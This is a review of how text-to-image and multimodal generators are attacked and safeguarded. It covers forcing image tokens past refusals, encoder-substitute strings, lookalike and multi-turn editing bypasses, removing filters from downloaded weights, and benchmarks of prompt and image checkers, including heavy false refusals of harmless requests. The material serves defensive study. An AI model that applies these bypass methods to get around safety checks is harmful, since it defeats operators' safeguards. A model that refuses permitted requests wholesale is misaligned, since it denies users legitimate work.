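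In such a network, a refusal competes with the picture at the first token. Suppose that after a request for a cat, words that open a refusal have a total probability of 0.98 and image tokens have 0.02. The model would nearly always refuse. But if the software accepts only image tokens at that point, it rescales their probabilities to

p′(w) = p(w) / Σ p(v),

where the sum covers all image tokens v. The chance of a picture rises from 2% to 100%, although the network itself has not changed.

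### Do substitutes for CLIP still work?

A direct test would use CLIP alone to find strings, then run them unchanged on each design, with the original prompts as a control. The available results only approximate such a test.

In the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, SneakyPrompt did about equally well on all seven generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which uses T5 as well as CLIP. If its prompts depended on CLIP alone, they should have done worse there. But the rest of each sentence may have conveyed the meaning, and the benchmark had no control to test this. *Reading Between the Pixels* used plain requests as a control, and SneakyPrompt barely beat them on newer generators. This fits the expectation that SneakyPrompt's substitute strings add little.

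Zheng and colleagues built an attack program that learns from the target model's responses, so extra encoders don't stop it. They report a 43% success rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, compared with 25% for the best earlier method they tried. The result doesn't show whether a string prepared for CLIP would also work on this model.

### Models that refuse in text but not in pictures

In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to models that handle both text and images. Another language model judged the results. Show-o2 refused 52% of 630 requests for harmful text, and Janus-Pro refused 40%. Neither refused any of the 390 requests for harmful pictures, and no other open model tested for image generation refused a picture request either.

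Peng and colleagues attribute this to the systems' structure, which separates image generation from the rest and makes refusal difficult. The results from Show-o2 and Janus-Pro support this explanation, because both models could still refuse in writing. Emu3 is weaker evidence because it refused only 2% of the text requests. Its developers trained it from scratch, so it may never have had much refusal training to lose. They could not test picture requests on GPT-4o or Chameleon, because image generation was unavailable for both.

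Combining the two abilities may also weaken refusals in text. Peng and colleagues measured the probability that each model would begin its answers to the 630 text requests with a refusal-like token. It was 94% for Qwen2.5-7B, but 17% for Tar-7B and almost zero for BAGEL, which are both built from Qwen2.5-7B. The first token is an imperfect guide to the full answer, though. The judge counted only 27% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as explicit refusals, even though 98% were safe. Show-o2, also built from Qwen2.5-7B, refused more often than the original but also gave more unsafe answers.

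The open models refused no requests, but only about 15% to 22% of requests produced a harmful picture, probably because many of these models draw poorly or misunderstand requests. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates for some of the same models, with 67% instead of 22% for BAGEL and 64% instead of 20% for Janus-Pro. It used different scenarios and a panel of three judges, so the rates from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

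Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. When GPT-5 refused a text request, the model usually wrote the refusal itself. Both services refused image requests only by blocking them outright, which suggests that separate filters stopped them. OpenAI's 2025 addendum lists refusals by the chat model as the first safeguard, so the tests may have reached the image generator without going through the chat model.

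### Requests spread over several turns

OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* explains that users of GPT-4o can refine a picture in conversation. This creates a risk that a user will get a banned picture through a series of allowed requests. Suppose an operator allows cats and sofas but bans pictures of a cat on a sofa. A user asks for a living room with a sofa, then for a cat on the rug, then for the cat to sit somewhere softer. A filter that checks each message separately finds nothing to block. To enforce the rule, the service has to check the whole conversation or the resulting picture.

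Lee and colleagues measured this with 781 harmful target scenes. They requested each scene in four ways: with a single text prompt, with a single edit of an existing picture, by combining several pictures, and through a four-turn conversation that creates a picture and then edits it three times. The single text prompt is the control. The table gives the percentage of outputs that the judges found harmful.

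| Model | Single prompt | Single edit | Combined pictures | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1 | 57.4 | – | 53.9 |
| BAGEL | 66.8 | 55.0 | – | 60.2 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 26.1 | 17.4 |

Spreading the request over four turns raised the rate by 10 points on Gemini 2.5 and by 5 on GPT-5. With 781 scenes, sampling error alone could produce a gap of about 4.5 points, so the GPT-5 result is barely distinguishable from chance. Four turns worked less well than one prompt on all eight open models that supported both versions. This makes sense because these models had no filter to get around, and each extra edit can lose part of the scene.

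Two of the three judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller version of GPT-5, were closely related to the systems being tested. Their average ratings still correlated strongly with those of three human annotators (r = 0.96).

Current services also seem to react more to an editing instruction than to the picture being edited. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) found that Gemini allowed about 13% of edits with an unsafe instruction and GPT about 18%, and the picture's safety made almost no difference. With neutral instructions, the picture mattered more, changing the share of allowed edits by 14 and 16 percentage points for the two services. This makes them poorly suited to catching gradual editing, where the last instruction may be harmless and most of the problem is already in the picture.

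GPT also refused every edit that used one of the unsafe instructions but allowed a third of the edits that used another, although a moderation model had scored the two instructions the same. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* suggests that individual words, such as "inappropriate", trigger refusals. If so, part of a modern service's protection works much like a word list. Comparing two instructions can't establish that the wording caused the refusals, since the instructions may also have differed in what they asked for.

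### What developers report

OpenAI's 2025 addendum to its GPT-4o system card, a document on the model's risks and safeguards, describes checks at several stages. The chat model can refuse to start image generation, and classifiers check the prompt and any uploaded pictures. The finished image is also checked, in part by a model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies. One safeguard refuses requests for the style of a living artist, so it would not cover dead artists such as Van Gogh.

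The addendum also shows what the chat model's refusals add to the other filters and what they cost. The table gives percentages.

| Test prompts | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, with chat refusals | Allowed requests refused, filters only | Allowed requests refused, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human testers | 4.5 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 14.4 |
| Written by a program | 3.1 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 17.0 |
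| Based on real use | 7.1 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

On the human testers' prompts, chat refusals prevented about a third of the remaining unsafe outputs but more than doubled the wrongful refusals. Chat refusals had little effect on the results for prompts based on real use.

OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) compares an instant mode with a thinking mode that reasons before generating an image. OpenAI wrote prompts to provoke violations and had a model grade the resulting images before any were blocked, using the consensus of ten judgments.

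| | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Violating pictures before blocking | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of these caught by the prompt check | 77% | 48% |
| Share caught by the image check | 87% | 77% |
| Share caught by either | 96% | 87.5% |
| Violating pictures left, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

OpenAI says the drop from 22.0% to 6.7% came from training the thinking model to turn harmful requests into harmless ones. A user who asks for a banned cat might get a picture of an empty sofa instead of a refusal. That picture would count as a successful attack in a bypass rate, which is another reason not to rely on bypass rates for these systems.

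The thinking mode produced less than a third as many violating pictures, but the checkers caught a smaller share of them, so nearly the same proportion got through. The checkers probably caught a smaller share because the model had already dealt with the obvious requests, leaving them the subtle ones. The two checks mostly missed different pictures. In thinking mode, the image check missed 23% and the prompt check missed 52%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 12%, which is close to the actual 12.5%.

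OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a new check that considers uploaded pictures and instructions together, which should help against edits that are harmful only in combination. Unsafe pictures got through for 1.1% and 1.4% of prompts on the two new models and for 1.6% on Images 2.0. OpenAI notes that none of these differences is statistically significant. These rates do not conflict with the 0.9% from April, since the prompts were probably different.

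The larger of the two models avoided unsafe output in different ways depending on the subject. It blocked 89% of the prompts about sexual content but only 12% of those about hate, for which it usually produced a harmless picture instead. OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts it used in each category, but the percentages fit 193 prompts for sexual content and 39 for extremism. If those counts are right, the true rate of unsafe output for extremism could be as high as about 7%, even though the reported rate is 0%.

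Image models that can write legible text pose an additional risk because their pictures may contain instructions. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0, an expert judged that a few infographics about dangerous biological or chemical substances were accurate enough that they might help a novice. Accuracy matters as much for such pictures as it does for a chatbot's answers.

The 2025 addendum reported how often the safeguards refused harmless requests, but neither of the 2026 cards does. They also lack success rates for multi-turn editing and for particular kinds of attack, so they don't show how well the systems resist semantic substitution. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) gives even less information about safety. It lists prohibited content, red-teaming and measures such as safety filtering, and refers readers to the card for the underlying Gemini 3 Flash model for more. It includes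 detailed ratings of picture quality and editing but no figures for unsafe images.

OpenAI's rates of around 1% are far below the 26% that Lee and colleagues measured for GPT-5. The two tests probably used different versions of the image model. OpenAI also graded pictures against its own policy, whereas Lee and colleagues used their own list of harms and used prompts that hid each harmful element in an ordinary setting.

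### Does better language understanding help?

In the same system, a better language model might both recognise disguised requests that an older filter would miss and help the generator draw from indirect descriptions that an older generator would have misread. Suppose an old generator draws a cat from 100 different descriptions and its safeguards recognise 80 of them, missing 20. If a new generator draws a cat from 150 descriptions and its safeguards still recognise 80%, they miss 30. To miss only 20, they would have to recognise 130, or 87%.

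A language model used only as an encoder improves the images but not the safeguards. Qwen-Image had the highest rate of harmful images from single prompts of the models Lee and colleagues tested. This supports the view that the gap between image generation and safeguards widens, though Qwen-Image also ran without the filters that protect the commercial services.

Lee and colleagues also argue that better models are less safe. They report a correlation of 0.53 between how well models follow image prompts and how often they produce harmful pictures. That figure appears to rest on only four models, too few to support a trend. The correlation becomes negative, about −0.28, when calculated with the averages over all image tasks that they list for the same four models.

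The best evidence that understanding helps is the drop from 22.0% to 6.7% in OpenAI's thinking mode. But OpenAI had specifically trained that model to make harmful requests harmless, so understanding may not explain all of the improvement. Models can also be bad at judging whether their own pictures are safe. When Lee and colleagues asked each model whether its outputs were unsafe, most of the leading models agreed with the outside judges only about 60% of the time. A model whose outputs were 60% unsafe could reach that score by calling all of them unsafe.

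The answer also depends on the kind of substitute. Invented strings that rely on CLIP should lose most of their effect as CLIP's role shrinks. Substitutes in ordinary language are harder to defend against. Mustafa and colleagues reported success rates of up to 74% for plain-sentence attacks on systems that included Gemini, Sora and Qwen, though they had no control. Even GPT-5 could not reliably recognise metaphor-based prompts from the text.

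Lookalike substitutions, such as salt for snow, are even harder to detect because the prompt contains no disguised request. A model that could predict how the picture would look might refuse to draw the salt, but it would then also refuse a cookery blogger who wanted a picture of salt.

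## Defences and what each one stops

An operator can screen the prompt's words or embedding, screen the finished picture, or change how the generator responds. Each measure misses some substitutes, and most also block some harmless requests. A request for salt that looks like snow, for example, gets past almost any check on the prompt, but other substitutes are easier to stop.

### Word lists and dictionary checks

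Jin and colleagues tested ten prompt checkers on 10,000 harmless prompts from real users and 5,750 harmful ones. The harmful set combined 3,750 ordinary requests with 2,000 adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion. The word list detected 15.6% of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 1.6% of the harmless ones. It did best on abuse (47%) and worst on disinformation (6%) and illegal activity (8%).

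Checking a prompt against a word list takes about a millisecond, but it stops only prompts that contain a listed word, so every kind of substitute gets past unless the new text happens to include one. A list that matches letters anywhere in the prompt can also block innocent words, as when a ban on "cat" blocks "education". Matching only whole words avoids this but misses "cats" until somebody adds the plural.

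A dictionary check rejects prompts containing strings that aren't words. This stops most invented strings, but it also rejects typos, unusual names and many foreign words. It doesn't stop substitutes made of ordinary words, and SneakyPrompt worked nearly as well with those.

Deleting the odd strings from a prompt and accepting the rest may be worse than rejecting the whole prompt. Some of the adversarial prompts in the benchmark had been cleaned this way. GPT-4o detected 99% of the uncleaned prompts but only 88% of the cleaned ones, and GPT-4o-mini showed almost the same drop. The gibberish had apparently made the prompts easier to detect. Some of the cleaned prompts may have become harmless, though, in which case the models were right to pass them.

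### Text classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise a harmful request that contains no listed word. The three small classifiers in the benchmark detected 41% to 83% of harmful prompts and took 17 to 31 milliseconds each. The one that detected 83% also blocked 15% of the harmless prompts. Among the commercial services, Google's detected 76% of harmful prompts with 10% false alarms, OpenAI's detected 44% with 0.1%, and Azure's detected 32% with 0.2%.

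These rates depend on where the developer sets the threshold for blocking, but the AUROC does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's service had the highest AUROC of all the checkers, 0.93, but detected fewer than half of the harmful prompts because its threshold blocked only the clearest cases. An operator with access to the scores could catch many more by setting a lower threshold.

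Classifiers often do well against invented strings, presumably because the rest of the prompt still resembles their training examples. Two of the small classifiers detected 98% of the uncleaned MMA-Diffusion prompts. Classifiers do worse against fluent rewrites, as the earlier tests with PromptTune showed, and on subjects their training data barely covers. The classifier with the highest detection rate recognised 94% of hateful prompts but only 45% of those about copyright.

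### Checkers that work on embeddings

An invented string works because the text encoder places it near the blocked word. A checker that uses the encoder's output should therefore work from roughly the same information as the generator. The simplest version compares the prompt's single CLIP vector with the vector for "cat", but the other words in the prompt reduce the similarity.

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, tackled this dilution with a small network on top of the generator's own text encoder. For each concept on the operator's list, the network uses cross-attention to give more weight to the tokens related to that concept. In "a tabby asleep on a sofa", a check for cats should put most of the weight on "tabby". The network combines the weighted token vectors into one vector h and compares it with a vector h꜀ for the concept. The checker blocks the prompt if

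1 − cos(h, h꜀) < γ

for any concept on the list, where γ is a threshold.

The network was trained on pairs of prompts from a language model, which wrote a prompt about each concept and then rewrote it without the concept, changing as little as possible. A harmless example of a pair is "a cat sleeps on a sofa" and "a child sleeps on a sofa". Training pulls the first prompt's vector towards the vector for "cat" and pushes the second prompt's vector away. Without the near-identical safe prompts, the AUROC on synonyms fell from 0.91 to 0.61.

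The table shows the percentage of prompts each method classified correctly. The concepts were on the operator's list but not in the training data. Half of the prompts were safe, so a checker that let everything through would score 50%.

| Method | Concept named outright | Synonym | Adversarial string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5 | 48.2 | 49.4 |
| Similarity of CLIP vectors | 67.2 | 57.2 | 53.3 |
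| Small language model | 74.6 | 75.7 | 86.2 |
| Latent Guard | 86.7 | 82.4 | 81.9 |

The word list did best on prompts that named the concept and was useless on other prompts. Latent Guard lost only a few points on synonyms and adversarial strings. It added about a millisecond per prompt with 578 concepts, while the language model took 0.38 seconds.

The adversarial strings were a relatively easy test for Latent Guard, because the program that produced them looked for text with the same embedding as the original prompt, and Latent Guard checks that embedding. A harder test would search for text that Latent Guard passes but the generator still draws as the concept.

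Latent Guard also depends on its concept list. On Unsafe Diffusion, an outside set of prompts, its accuracy fell from 79% to 60% when the researchers removed half of the concepts. They had tuned the threshold separately for each outside dataset, so an operator who can't do that may get worse results even with the full list.

*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn the text embedding back into ordinary language, which the system then checks. If an invented string's embedding makes the generator draw a cat, the translation should contain "cat" or something close to it, which even a word list might catch. *GuardT2I* reports that the method beats the moderation services of OpenAI and Microsoft Azure by a wide margin on adversarial prompts. At their usual thresholds, however, those services detected only 71% and 63% of the uncleaned adversarial prompts in the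 benchmark, so they are a modest standard to beat.

*SafeGuider* (2025) includes the kind of harder test that Latent Guard's evaluation lacked. SafeGuider is a checker that examines the vector for the end-of-prompt marker. Its developers adapted the MMA-Diffusion search to keep the prohibited meaning while getting past the checker, and they report a low success rate for this attack. They could also fool the checker by altering the vector directly, but could not turn the altered vector back into a prompt that someone could type.

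They attribute the low success rate to a conflict between the attacker's goals, much as Xiong and colleagues did for Semantic Surgery. The conflict is weaker for lookalikes such as salt, which can produce a snowy picture without meaning snow. Embedding checkers are therefore best at stopping strings that depend on the encoder, fairly good at stopping synonyms, and likely to miss lookalikes.

### Language models as checkers

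A language model can follow a paraphrase and draw on general knowledge, so it should recognise "frozen flakes that fall from clouds" as snow. In the benchmark, GPT-4o had the highest detection rate of any prompt checker, 91%. It also did much better than the classifiers on subjects they had barely covered, detecting 94% of disinformation prompts and 88% of copyright prompts.

One model used to screen prompts detected most harmful prompts but also blocked 55% of harmless ones. When Jin and colleagues added worked examples to its instructions, false alarms fell to 29% and detection fell to 87%. For GPT-4o-mini, examples cut false alarms from 14% to 7% and detection from 84% to 77%. Its detection of copyright prompts dropped from 56% to 34%, but its detection of harassment hardly changed.

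A language model designed for moderation is not necessarily better. Llama Guard 3 flagged no prompts, harmful or harmless, and took 1.4 seconds per prompt. Its AUROC of 0.66 shows that its scores separated harmful from harmless prompts somewhat better than chance, so the threshold or the instructions may have been wrong for it.

A prompt that asks for a harmless lookalike, such as salt in place of a drug, also gets past a language model used as a filter, unless the model blocks every request for salt. A prompt can argue with a language model or give it a competing task, which doesn't work on an ordinary classifier.

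### What false alarms cost

Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. The table applies the benchmark's detection and false-alarm rates to them.

| Prompt checker | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Share of blocked prompts that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 16 | 153 | 9% |
| Small classifier with the highest detection rate | 83 | 1,447 | 5% |
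| Google's moderation service | 76 | 953 | 7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 44 | 14 | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 5,426 | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 77 | 661 | 10% |

GPT-4o catches 14 more harmful prompts than GPT-4o-mini with examples, but it also blocks almost 4,800 more harmless ones. Few operators could run a service that refuses more than half of its ordinary customers. Even with GPT-4o-mini with examples, nine out of ten blocked prompts are harmless, because harmless prompts are so much more common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts were harmful, more than half of the prompts it blocked would be harmful.

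The number caught also depends on the mix of harmful prompts. The benchmark's overall rates include the adversarial prompts, which GPT-4o-mini detected more often than ordinary harmful ones. The version with examples detected about 69% of the ordinary ones, so if all 100 harmful prompts were ordinary, it would catch about 69 rather than 77.

When a filter wrongly blocks a harmless prompt, the user will probably reword it and try again. Repeated rewording is therefore a weaker sign of bad intent, which makes it harder for operators to identify attackers by their earlier requests.

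GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, so the figures in the table describe older checkers. OpenAI's April 2026 tests of its own prompt check can't replace those figures because the tests don't include a false-alarm rate.

### Making the text encoder less sensitive

Some defences change the text encoder instead of checking its output. Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed a training method called LEAF, which makes CLIP's embeddings less sensitive to small changes in spelling.

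For each caption S, the method looks for a version S′ that differs by one character and moves the embedding as far as possible. It then adjusts the encoder to reduce the effect of that change. If f₀ is the original encoder and f the one in training, the aim is to minimise

max ‖f₀(S) − f(S′)‖²,

where the maximum covers the permitted one-character changes. Suppose the original encoder gives "a cat on a sofa" the invented embedding (0.6, 0.8), and the new encoder gives "a caz on a sofa" (0.2, 0.9). The squared distance is 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17, and training tries to bring it towards zero. Because the target is always the original encoder's output, a developer can put the new encoder into an existing generator without retraining the denoiser.

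The search is not allowed to make edits that create another English word, such as changing "cat" to "car". Such a change should alter the embedding, and an encoder trained to ignore it would stop distinguishing words with different meanings. Without this rule, one CLIP model's accuracy at recognising photographs fell from about 75% to 65.5%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the encoders by having CLIP sort news articles into topics after an attacker had changed one character in each. Accuracy rose from 44.5% with the original text encoder to 63.2% with the new one, and accuracy on unaltered articles fell by less than a percentage point. When they put the new encoders into SDXL, pictures from altered prompts also matched the original captions better.

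Training the encoder on one-character changes mainly protects against typos and attacks like the one by Zhuang and colleagues, not against substitution. "Kitten" is many edits away from "cat", and this training doesn't make the encoder treat the two words differently. It shouldn't, because the encoder needs to represent the meaning of both. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say they did not study robustness to whole-token changes, partly because such changes often alter a sentence's meaning.

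A robust encoder can help a user get past a word list. If somebody types "caat", the list finds no match, but the encoder ignores the extra letter, so the generator is more likely to draw a cat. The encoder also helps an embedding checker, because it places "caat" close enough to "cat" for the checker to flag it. A robust encoder is therefore more useful with an embedding checker than with a word list.

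An experiment by Abad Rocamora and colleagues also has some bearing on invented strings. They took the embeddings of 100 captions and searched for text that would reproduce them. The text they found contained 34% of the original words with the standard version of CLIP's larger text encoder, and 46% with the LEAF version. With LEAF, an attacker who searches for text with the embedding of "cat" might therefore be more likely to find the word "cat" itself, which a word list would block. But the search also got closer to its target with LEAF, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 instead of 0.89, which could help an attacker who excludes the blocked words from the search. Only a test with real substitutes could show which effect is larger.

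### Changing the picture instead of refusing

A prompt that passes the checks reaches the generator. Concept removal and Semantic Surgery are meant to keep the banned concept out of the picture from the start. *Disciplined Diffusion* lets the generator draw a provisional picture and then blurs the banned part.

If the system's prompt checker flags a request, the system divides the image latent of the provisional picture into patches. It adds noise to one patch at a time, decodes the result and measures how much the picture's similarity to the harmful concept falls. If the concept is "cat" and the picture shows a cat on a sofa, adding noise to a patch with the cat's head should lower the similarity a lot, while adding it to a patch of the wall behind should change little. The system blurs the patches with the largest effect and returns the picture, so the user gets a sofa with a blurred shape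 on it.

The argument for this design is that programs such as SneakyPrompt learn from refusals, and returning a picture for every request denies them a clear yes or no. This makes the feedback less convenient but doesn't remove it, because an attacker can still see the blur and a program could measure how well the picture matches the request. A stronger argument is that when there is a false alarm, a harmless user loses part of a picture instead of all of it.

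The researchers tested the method only for nudity and only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They report that a detector found 97% to 99.7% fewer exposed body parts in the protected model's pictures than in the unprotected model's. With Stable Diffusion's own image checker, the reduction was 71% to 75% on the same prompts.

Several of the other results are hard to reconcile with these:

- The full system removes 99.5% of detected nudity in the main comparison but 92.8% in a test of its components, on what appears to be the same set of prompts.
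- The prompt checker flags about 99% of the SneakyPrompt prompts. A version that blocks every flagged prompt should therefore remove nearly all the nudity, but its reported figure is 74.5%.
- Between 14% and 24% of adversarial prompts still produced pictures that Stable Diffusion's checker judged harmful. Some of these may be false alarms, and the body-part detector may also fail to recognise parts that are blurred but still visible.

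The approach should work best for concepts that occupy a specific part of the picture. It can blur a cat, but Van Gogh's style covers the whole canvas, so there is no single region to blur. The approach also depends on the prompt checker, since it doesn't catch a substitute that the checker fails to flag. For each flagged prompt, the system has to decode and score one altered picture per patch, so a fine grid requires a lot of computation.

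The same experiments tested two other changes to the generator. Safe-CLIP retrains the text encoder so that its embeddings no longer contain prohibited concepts, and it reduced detected nudity by only 34% to 48%. SafeGen changes the layers that relate one part of the picture to another, so it doesn't depend on the prompt. It reduced detected nudity by 93% to 99%, which suggests that acting on the picture is more effective than acting on the text, at least for nudity.

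### Checking the finished picture

An image checker that receives only the picture treats every kind of substitute alike, because it doesn't process the prompt's wording. It can also catch unsafe pictures that nobody meant to request, which even a perfect prompt checker would miss because the prompts themselves are safe. *ART* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that safe prompts can trigger such pictures.

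Jin and colleagues tested image checkers on about 6,000 harmless and 5,400 harmful pictures, all AI-generated and labelled by people. The table gives percentages, with times for the checkers they ran themselves.

| Image checker | Harmful pictures detected | Harmless pictures flagged | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 41.0 | 6.4 | 0.14 |
| Multihead Detector | 53.5 | 4.2 | 0.20 |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9 | 4.1 | 12.6 |
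| Azure's moderation service | 21.4 | 0.1 | – |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.0 | 0.3 | – |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 2.9 | – |

GPT-4o was by far the best picture checker. If 100 of 10,000 pictures were harmful, it would catch about 86 of them and block about 287 harmless ones. If it checked 10,000 prompts instead, with 100 of them harmful, it would catch 91 and block 5,426 harmless ones. One likely reason is that a prompt gives only partial information about the picture, so a cautious model blocks many harmless prompts. The harmless pictures may also have been easier to classify than the harmless prompts, because Jin and colleagues used a ranking of harmfulness to choose which prompts to generate pictures from.

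Even GPT-4o missed about one harmful picture in seven, and most of the other checkers missed more than half. The operator has also already used the computation needed to generate the picture by the time the checker runs. LlavaGuard took over 12 seconds to check each picture, about four times as long as one of the generators described earlier took to generate one.

Some harms can't be identified from the picture alone. A checker can recognise an intimate image but can't determine whether the person in it consented, and a photograph of a flood may be used as an illustration or as disinformation. People also disagree about whether some pictures are harmful, and a better classifier won't resolve that disagreement.

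Attackers can also target image checkers directly. *Mirage* reports getting past three of them in systems that accept a picture as part of the request.

### When layers help

Since every checker misses something, operators usually combine several. The benefit depends on whether the second checker catches what the first one missed:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) · P(second misses, given that the first missed).

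Suppose an operator checks prompts with GPT-4o-mini, given examples, and images with GPT-4o. The prompt checker misses 23% of harmful cases and the image checker misses 14%. If their errors are independent, about 3% of harmful cases get past both (0.23 × 0.14). If the prompt checker also misses every case the image checker misses, 14% get past both, and the prompt checker adds false alarms without stopping any more harmful cases.

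False alarms accumulate in either case unless both checkers flag the same harmless requests. With independent errors, the two checkers together would block

1 − (1 − 0.067) × (1 − 0.029) ≈ 9.4%

of harmless requests, or about 930 out of 9,900.

Whether real filters fail independently varies by system. In the thinking mode of OpenAI's Images 2.0, the prompt and image checks together missed almost exactly as many violating pictures as they would if their failures were independent. In the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, harmful prompts still succeeded 9% of the time with all four filters in place, compared with 12% for the best filter alone. If the filters had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1.4%, so a prompt that got past one filter was evidently much more likely to get past the others.

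Checkers share errors when they rely on the same source of information. Several of the image classifiers in the benchmark use CLIP's features, so a picture that CLIP represents badly may fool all of them. Checkers can also have the same gaps in coverage. None of the seven word-list, small-classifier and commercial prompt checkers detected even half of the copyright prompts, so stacking them would help less with copyright than one would expect from seven checkers. A prompt checker and an image checker receive different information, which makes them a better pair than two prompt checkers.

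Defence layers are less likely to fail independently when someone is attacking them. A program that searches for prompts against the whole system keeps only those that get past every layer, so it selects for errors the layers share. Error rates measured on ordinary harmful prompts will therefore overstate the protection against a determined search.

Layers can also interfere with one another. Disciplined Diffusion removed 99.5% of detected nudity by itself, but 95.8% when combined with Erased Stable Diffusion and 98.2% when combined with the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. The differences may be partly noise, and the other methods may also alter pictures in ways that make the prohibited region harder to find.

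### Models that people run themselves

All of this assumes that the operator controls the computer. Zhang and colleagues divide safeguards into external ones, which detect or correct a harmful prompt before it reaches the generator, and internal ones, which change the generator's parameters or features. An external checker is a separate program that the generator doesn't need, so somebody who downloads the weights can leave it out.

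The same applies to any defence that a user can swap out or skip. LEAF's encoder fits into an existing generator without further training, so a user can put the original encoder back just as easily. Disciplined Diffusion's blurring happens after the picture is generated, so a user can save the unblurred picture first.

When a user downloads a model, the only defences in the file are changes to the weights, and a skilled user can try to reverse those by further training. A developer can make this harder by filtering the training data, so that the model never learns much about the prohibited content. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on data filtered this way. In the Disciplined Diffusion tests, its pictures contained 48% to 66% fewer exposed body parts than those of version 1.4, with no checker running.
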